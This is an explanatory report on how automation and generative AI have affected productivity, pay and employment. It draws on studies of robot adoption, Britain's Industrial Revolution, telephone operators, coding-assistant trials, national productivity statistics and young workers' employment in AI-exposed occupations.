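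Studies of firms tend to find more favourable effects than studies of workers. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, found that Spanish manufacturers raised output by 20–25% within four years of adopting robots and employed about 10% more people than they otherwise would have, though labour costs fell as a share of their total costs.

But a firm can add jobs by taking customers from its rivals. The same study found substantial job losses at Spanish firms that did not adopt robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) reported a similar pattern in France, where adopters expanded, competitors shrank, and overall industry employment fell. So an employer can truthfully say that automation created jobs at the company even when the industry has fewer jobs overall.

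In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), Bessen and colleagues found that Dutch firms that automated grew faster than those that did not, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Successful firms seem to be the ones that can afford new systems, so comparing firms that automate with those that don't makes automation look better for jobs than it is.

### Sixty years of waiting in industrial Britain

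The Industrial Revolution is often cited against pessimists because machines eventually made British workers far richer, but it is also one of the best examples for pessimists because wages first lagged far behind output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimated that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, near the end of the period of slow wage growth.

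Allen's explanation resembles the difference between the short and long run in the economy of 100 tasks. New machinery made capital scarce and profitable. Factory owners reinvested their profits, and once they had built up enough capital, wages began to catch up. The theory was right about the long run, but for many people the delay lasted their whole working lives.

Other historians doubt that the pause was so severe. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, used builders' wages and a different price index and found larger gains, though Allen rejects that index. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, object that most estimates of annual income multiply a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked. They used the pay of men on yearly contracts and concluded that the usual estimates understate the working year in the industrial period. If they are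 right, annual incomes grew faster than Allen's figures suggest, but partly because people worked more.

Even if Allen's numbers are right, other things besides machines also put pressure on wages. Britain's population roughly doubled, and the country was at war with France for two decades. The episode shows that wages can trail output for a very long time during a technological revolution, but it is weaker evidence that the technology caused the lag.

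### The telephone operators, and the jobs that replaced theirs

Telephone switchboards in the United States provide a cleaner historical case. Operating one was among the most common jobs for young women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national network, city by city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the differences in timing between cities to estimate the effects of the change.

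Most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Young women who reached working age afterwards were still just as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work, including some new kinds of job, grew to replace switchboard work. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work ten years later.

The Dutch results look much the same on this point, though they come from nearly a century later and a far more generous welfare state. In both cases, much of the harm fell on people who already held the jobs. Most of it would not have shown up in statistics on total employment or average pay, where a young typist's new job offsets an older operator's lost one.

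That recovery depended on new tasks, and many have appeared. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traced job titles through decades of US census records and found that most people now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940. It also used patents to distinguish inventions that automate an occupation's work from those that make its output more useful. The automating inventions reduced demand for workers in the affected occupations, while those that made output more useful increased it. Only the negative effect of automation has grown stronger over the past four decades.

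The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factory and clerical occupations with middling pay. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A machinist or typist without a degree who loses a job to a machine can still find another, but it is now less likely to pay as much.

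## Is AI making workers and firms more productive?

Generative AI speeds up many tasks, and American workers estimate that by mid-2026 it was saving them about 2% of their working hours. Its effect on company results is harder to detect, and it probably explains only a small part of recent US productivity growth. The size of the gain matters to workers as well as firms, because machines that replace people while adding little to output are the most likely to lower average pay.

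### Assistants

The best-known evidence of a productivity gain comes from customer-support staff at a software company. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond published *Generative AI at Work* in 2025, but their data are from 2020 and 2021, when the company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The assistant used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the average gain at 14–15% and the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced staff gained little, perhaps because the model had learned from chats like theirs.

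*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to try again, an objective measure of quality. Ratings rose for weaker staff but fell for the best ones.

Software developers are the most closely studied group. In an early laboratory test, those using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, finished a small programming task 56% faster. Gains in real jobs were smaller. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes randomised trials of Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The trials found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff, though the estimate is imprecise. An earlier analysis, cited in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in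 the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), found that pull requests (batches of code that developers submit for colleagues to check) rose by 13–22% at Microsoft and 8–9% at Accenture.

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 and early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

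The slowdown was measured with old models and people who knew their code extremely well, so it is a poor guide to AI's effect now. The misjudgement matters more, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity consists of people's own estimates of the time they saved.

### Agents

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files, run tests and fix their own mistakes. The raw results in METR (2026) suggest AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown.

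In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained that the trial no longer produced reliable results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

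A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers leave out tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If she leaves three of those five out of the trial, it will find a saving of only 14%. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

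One alternative is to give everybody the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design, in which participants spent up to eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. Those randomly given Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered one narrow task and compared two recent models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI. Still, it suggests that results from early 2026 are already out of date.

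Technical workers give even higher estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

Company records avoid that problem. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's equivalent completed 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers already had older AI tools, so this gain was in addition to any from those, and it lasted throughout the four months. But the engineers chose whether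 to adopt, and some may have done so when they were starting a busy project. Pull requests are also a rough measure of output, since one can contain anything from a corrected typo to a new product.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more code back for changes.

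If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to produce a feature and reviewing it takes 20%, an agent that halves the writing time cuts the total by 20%. If reviews then take 50% longer, the saving falls to 10%. The real figures could be worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. By May 2026 developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than output.

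### From hours saved to national output

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a national sample of US workers every quarter. The share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers who had used it for their job in the previous week also estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. The average estimated saving across all workers, including those who never use AI, rose from 1.4% of hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

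The largest gain in national output per hour that these savings could produce follows from simple arithmetic:

1. Work that would have taken 100 hours without AI now takes 97.8 hours.
2. If workers fill the other 2.2 hours with equally valuable work, or employers cut those hours without losing output, output per hour rises by 100 ÷ 97.8, or about 2.2%.
3. A year earlier, the saving was 1.8% of hours, which would have raised output per hour by about 1.8%.
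4. The increase in time savings over the year could therefore have added at most about 0.4% to output per hour.

US productivity grew 2.1% over roughly the same year, so AI time savings could account for at most about a sixth of that growth.

The contribution was probably smaller. Time saved adds nothing to output if a worker spends it on a longer break, and someone who finishes sooner still needs equipment, customers and colleagues to produce more. The survey's economists, Bick, Blandin and Deming, converted their early results more cautiously. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), they reported that AI users saved 5.4% of their hours and that this implied a 1.1% gain for the whole workforce.

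But the 2.2% upper limit is based only on the hours people report saving, valued at the average worker's output. If the people who save time produce 50% more per hour than average, the limit rises to about 3.3%. The survey may also miss improvements in the quality of work, and work that nobody would have attempted without AI.

The ceiling on productivity gains is low mainly because people use AI for so little of their working time. Each hour of use saves about 20 minutes, close to the ratio in *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026). At that rate, using AI for 30% of hours would save about 10% of them, though the saving could be smaller because people have probably started with the tasks where AI helps most. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use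 AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it.

### Why so few firms see an effect

Most executives say AI has not changed their firm's productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of firms used AI, including older kinds such as robotics and image processing, and 41% used language models to produce text. Yet 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and the average estimated gain was 0.29%.

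That average is rough because executives could choose only no effect, a change of up to 5% or a change of more than 5%. The researchers counted the smaller change as 2.5% and the larger one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might have chosen "no effect". Still, US workers reported saving about 2% of their hours at the time, while US executives estimated a productivity gain of less than 0.3%. Either workers overestimate the time they save, much of that time never turns into sales, or executives don't notice the gains.

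Executives expect larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% across the four countries and 2.3% in the United States. Their past forecasts of sales and employment were fairly accurate, but the effect of a new technology is harder to forecast because, even afterwards, nobody can observe what sales would have been without it.

A more recent survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found the same contrast between individuals and companies. 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. But only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations had moved beyond pilot projects. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI,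 so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

Suppose a company has a payroll of $50 million and a profit of $10 million. If AI saves 2% of staff time, that time is worth $1 million. If the company cuts its payroll by that amount, profit rises by $1 million, or 10%, before the cost of the AI. If staff instead spend the time on work that doesn't raise sales or cut costs, such as polishing presentations, profit falls by the cost of the AI. Even when productivity improves, profit may stay flat because competition can force the company to pass its savings on to customers through lower prices.

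The firms McKinsey found most successful redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. This redesign may explain their results, although well-run companies are probably better at both reorganising and making money. Whether employees adopt AI can also depend on their colleagues. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer tried a new agent were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it.

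Public statements by companies are less useful. St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, whom they want to impress. Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code, but that share does not measure how much more useful software the company produces. Outsiders also have little information about the firms that use AI most intensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

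### Is AI behind the rise in US productivity?

US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports growth of 2.1% for the year as a whole. CME Group lists annual growth of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. Annual growth was therefore fastest before agents came into wide use and has slowed as people have used AI more, which doesn't suggest that AI is the main cause.

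AI has probably had such a small effect on productivity that data revisions alone could hide it. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked, which raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That increase is half the maximum that extra time savings from AI could have added to productivity growth over the past year.

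Economists look for the causes of productivity growth by dividing it into three parts, which RAND describes as better labour quality, more capital per hour worked and total factor productivity. The last is the growth left after accounting for the other two, and economists often treat it as a measure of technical progress. AI can affect more than one part. A new data centre adds to capital even if nobody has found a profitable use for it yet, while a better way of working with AI should raise total factor productivity.

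Federal Reserve economists mostly doubt that AI explains the recent pickup in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Fed research reported by the International Business Times (*America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades*, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) described limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment, despite the excitement in financial markets.

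Two economists took different views in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Has AI really raised productivity?), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. One of them, Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity grew about 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% altogether, so AI's contribution was small even by this fairly optimistic estimate.

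Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD saw no large productivity gain from AI. He calculated that total factor productivity had not driven growth in 2024 and 2025 and had fallen in 2026. He spoke before the strong third quarter. Estimates of total factor productivity over such short periods are also unreliable, partly because they depend on how intensively firms use their existing equipment.

The best sign of an AI effect comes from the information sector. According to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. An AI effect should appear there first, and British information and communications firms reported the largest gains so far in Yotzov and colleagues' survey. But Mihov believes technology companies hired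 too many people during and after the pandemic. If so, laying off the extra workers would have raised output per hour even without AI.

### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox. The boom in productivity growth after 1995 suggested that computers had needed time to have an effect, but growth later slowed again.

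Electricity took even longer to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David argued that factories gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. An entrepreneur makes a similar argument about AI in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026). He or she predicts that the boom will not show up in productivity data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it.

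Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offered a more precise explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new technology requires firms to retrain staff, reorganise work and develop new products. This work is an investment, but statisticians count little of it as output, even though they count the hours people spend on it. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are investing and too high when the investment pays off.

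Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce goods worth $10 million a year. AI immediately makes each worker 2% more productive, but the firm moves five of them from production to redesigning how everyone works. When they finish, they return to production, and the new system raises output further.

| | Before AI | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced, which statisticians count | $10.0m | $9.7m | $10.8m |
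| Value of redesign work, which they do not count | $0 | $0.5m | $0 |
| True output | $10.0m | $10.2m | $10.8m |
| Measured change in productivity | | −3% | +11% |
| True change in productivity | | +2% | +6% |

Hours are the same throughout, so measured productivity falls by 3% when it has really risen by 2%. The later measured rise of 11% is nearly double the true rise of 6%. Part of that 6% is a return on the earlier redesign, but all of it would count as technical progress in total factor productivity because statisticians never recorded the investment.

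Furman thinks some firms are now in the dip because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but aren't yet producing more. He says a large majority have barely begun, while perhaps 10% have already made substantial gains. If the others catch up, productivity could keep rising for years even if the models stopped improving.

The J-curve theory is weak because it can be used to explain away almost any disappointing figure. US productivity has been growing at a respectable rate, so there is no visible dip, although growth might have been faster without the hidden investment. Less investment is hidden than in Solow's day because software and research now count as investment. The theory would be much easier to test if firms recorded how many hours they spend on retraining and reorganisation.

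### How large could the gain become?

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ enormously, even when economists use the same formula:

*gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving on each × labour's share of costs*

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs to two 2024 forecasts, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

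| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the inputs are multiplied together, so their forecast is ten times as large. A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic hosts on its website, uses a similar approach and gives three scenarios. Total factor productivity rises by 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over six years, depending mainly on how many tasks AI affects and how widely firms adopt it.

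Other forecasts cover much the same range. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI models, estimated in November 2025 that the models of the time could add 1.1 points a year to total factor productivity growth and 1.8 points to labour productivity growth. In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists predicted a gain of 1.5 points a year in labour productivity growth. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that he says some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

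Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low. His 27% cost saving came from early experiments, including the customer-support study with its GPT-3 assistant. His first three inputs together imply that AI will save 1.2% of labour costs after ten years, but American workers already report saving 2.2% of their hours. Using that figure instead in his formula gives a productivity gain of about 1.2%, nearly twice his forecast for the whole decade. This doesn't prove that the gain has already happened, because the comparison relies on workers' own estimates and ignores what firms pay for AI. But workers would have to be greatly overestimating their savings for the forecast to be right, and both the models and the time people spend using them have kept growing.

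He also expected AI to contribute little to science within ten years. Carollo and colleagues see signs that AI is already speeding up discovery, citing faster AI research and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The formula leaves out such gains, which could eventually matter more than the time office workers save.

The number of tasks worth automating is the input that depends most on firms, and better models alone do not determine it. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it, and a slow step such as code review can offset the gains from a faster one. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that AI is creating the potential for "massive productivity gains". The evidence from 2026 suggests that this potential is growing much faster than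 firms' use of it.

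## Has AI changed anyone's pay or job prospects yet?

In the best data so far, which run to the end of 2024, using generative AI had no measurable effect on people's average pay. Young Americans have had more trouble getting into the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI is one of several plausible causes.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to official monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupations. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, marketing professionals, accountants, office clerks and teachers. Any effect of AI on pay should have shown up early in these occupations. Danish firms can also hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

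Chatbot users did earn about 4% more than non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, and users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more. But users had also earned more before ChatGPT existed so, as with the German workers who used pencils, the tool had spread among people who were already better paid.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' earnings changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were almost identical, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. No single occupation showed a significant effect either, though those estimates are much less precise. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

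In Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement*, users reported saving about 3% of their working time. If that had made them 3% more productive and employers had passed on the whole gain as higher pay, the study would have detected the rise. It could have missed a rise of 1.5%, or half the gain. The results are therefore evidence against employers having passed on the whole gain, but they don't show that workers received nothing.

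Most of the saved time went into more work. About 85% of users spent it on other tasks, about 30% did more of the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks (people could give more than one answer). At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on tasks that did not exist before, compared with about 17% at workplaces that promoted them.

About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved generating content, and about 35% involved checking AI's output or its compliance with rules. Software developers fine-tuned coding assistants, and lawyers wrote policies on AI use. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring students' use of it. This monitoring may raise demand for labour, as new tasks do in the task model, but it is unlikely to make a school better off. Workers with new tasks had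 seen no extra growth in earnings.

Users changed occupation more often. By December 2024, their hours in their current occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, roughly as if four more in every hundred had moved into it since ChatGPT's release. The estimate falls to about 1.3% when it is averaged over the year and allows for different trends in the two groups.

AI users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' over about two years. This is weak evidence that AI helped them, because people often change occupation to earn more. A fairer comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation. The survey also covered only people who worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it included people who had moved into those occupations but missed anyone who had left for jobs outside them,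 such as an IT support specialist who had become a van driver.

Humlum and Vestergaard also looked for people who had lost out by following everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. Hours did not fall among people from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, relative to people from other workplaces.

### Young Americans in exposed jobs

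The best-known evidence of harm comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4 exposure score and followed employment in each group by age.

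They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception.

For every 100 people of that age in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. In the other three groups, the number rose from 100 to 110. If young employment in the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate, it would also have reached 110, so 89 is a shortfall of 19%.

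Only about half of the 19% gap is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth in less exposed work, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, using a different calculation that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

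The gap opened because firms hired fewer replacements when young workers left exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more people. Young workers left these jobs less often than before. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) similarly found that fewer people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, and that layoffs were not the main cause. Redundancy figures miss this decline in hiring because they do not count people who never got the job, such as a graduate looking for a first job as an analyst.

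The clearest sign of a link with AI is that employment changes differ according to how people in each occupation use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment among young workers fell most in occupations where users commonly handed over tasks. In occupations where people mainly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. This is the pattern we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, although the conversations come from only one company's product. Meng and Chen found a similar pattern in a national survey, but their results were too imprecise to rely on.

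### How large is the gap in other data?

Two other studies used government records of each employer's workers, which cover far more of the economy than ADP's data but show people's industries instead of their occupations. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared young workers in more and less exposed industries. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) also subtracted the corresponding change among older workers and repeated the analysis with a national household survey, the Current Population Survey.

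| Source of data | Ages | Data run to | Shortfall in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 22–25 | June 2026 | 19% |
| Government employer records (Tucker) | 22–24 | Mid-2025 | 12% |
| Government employer records, relative to older workers (Meng and Chen) | 22–24 | End of 2025 | 16% |
| Current Population Survey, relative to older workers (Meng and Chen) | 22–25 | September 2026 | 12% |

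The four figures all point to a shortfall, but they measure slightly different things, and the last depends heavily on how the data are weighted. It falls to about 2% if every combination of occupation and state counts equally, regardless of how many people work in each. The survey also shows almost no shortfall until mid-2025, whereas the payroll data show one widening since 2023.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth among young workers between the occupations most and least exposed to AI (the top and bottom fifths) was 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the Census Bureau's larger American Community Survey, it was only 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and disagree mostly on education, health and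 public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the discrepancy. The 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country, but a large gap in white-collar business services is probably real.

### Could something other than AI explain it?

Economists suspect many causes other than AI for the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, an economist who helps run the quarterly survey of time savings, dates the start of the fall to about six months before ChatGPT's release and concludes that something else caused it (OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026)). The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which fits that timing better.

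Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations by adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to rates. The gap was still 18 percentage points after the adjustment, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may be a poor guide to hiring at a software firm or a bank. Tucker used a different method and estimated that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025.

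Tucker also found that hiring in exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out. Very few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so the timing is weaker evidence that AI caused the drop than it first appears. Employers were either acting on what they expected AI to do or responding to something else.

Overhiring during the pandemic can explain only part of the fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Relative to the least exposed jobs, their employment in these jobs rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier rise, but a return to normal cannot explain the other 17. The fall was not confined to technology either, because leaving out computer occupations or technology firms made little difference.

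A general hiring freeze is harder to dismiss. Since 2022, American employers have hired and lost fewer people in both exposed and unexposed jobs, which is bad for people who don't yet have a job. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) calls the low hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. In another post in the series, EPI points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs, and argues that AI is therefore probably not the driver. That is a fair point about youth unemployment as a whole, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment diverged by exposure even among occupations that employ few graduates, which a general hiring freeze doesn't explain.

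Of the factors they tested, education most weakens the case that AI caused the 18-point gap. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points. The data are consistent with two explanations. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that a degree certifies, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

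Remote work is another possible explanation. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that it could explain the falling share of junior staff among new hires in jobs exposed to AI. In the payroll data, however, allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 to 15 points. The two studies use different data and define junior staff differently, and nobody has fully reconciled their results.

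Earlier recessions may be the hardest evidence to explain for anyone who blames AI. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the same government records for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years that followed each. The shortfall of young workers in exposed industries was about 15% in the first period and 18% in the second, compared with 16% now. Chatbots weren't doing junior work in 2001, so industries that score high on AI exposure evidently tend to shut out young people in bad times even without AI.

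Still, the latest episode differs from the earlier two. Employment of 35- to 44-year-olds in exposed industries fell by about 7% in both of those, but this time it seems to have risen slightly. The recent shortfall is also well outside the range that Meng and Chen found in most periods without a recession, though it looks less unusual when they compare exposed industries only with others in the same broad sector.

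AI could have contributed to this without starting it. Employers who had stopped recruiting because of high interest rates may have seen less reason to start again once software could do some of a trainee's work. That would fit both the early start and the continued widening, but no study has tested it directly.

### Do the firms that use AI hire fewer young people?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in the United States, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. This is the pattern we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff. Advertisements for junior jobs at these firms also became less likely to list tasks that AI could do.

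The Danish results are quite different. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates allow an effect of at most 0.33 points at encouraging workplaces, which made up 43% of the total. Encouraging chatbots at those workplaces could therefore explain at most 0.14 points (0.33 × 0.43), less than a quarter of the decline.

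The studies' results may differ because they measure adoption differently. The American research infers it from job advertisements that mention generative AI skills. A firm that recruits people to build AI into its operations has gone much further than one that tells staff they may use a chatbot, and it may also be restructuring for other reasons. The evidence on American firms is itself mixed. Meng and Chen cite research linking GitHub Copilot use to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

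Comparisons of adopters with other firms would also miss any employers that froze recruitment because they expected AI to do the work later.

### What a null result can hide

Studies of whole occupations, with all ages combined, mostly find no effect of AI on employment. One of the most cited is a tracker from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. The tracker uses the Current Population Survey and, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, shows little relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its change in employment. A follow-up that allows for other differences between occupations came to the same conclusion.

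A result like this is informative only if the study could have detected a realistic effect. Suppose there are 1,000 workers in exposed jobs, where AI saves 5% of hours, and 1,000 in other jobs, where it saves 0.5%. Employers then do the worst thing workers fear and turn every saved hour into a job cut:

1. Employment falls to 950 in the exposed jobs and 995 in the others.
2. Exposed employment is now about 4.5% lower relative to the other jobs.
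3. A survey that measures this gap with a margin of error of 6 percentage points would usually report no significant effect.

Meng and Chen re-created the Budget Lab's comparison and estimated that employment in exposed occupations grew about 1% more than in others between early 2022 and early 2026. The confidence interval ran from about 5% less to about 8% more. Their calculations imply that turning all reported time savings into job cuts would have lowered employment in exposed occupations by about 4.5% relative to others, which is just inside the interval. The finding of no effect is therefore compatible with employers having cut a job for every job's worth of time that AI saved, and also with AI having created jobs.

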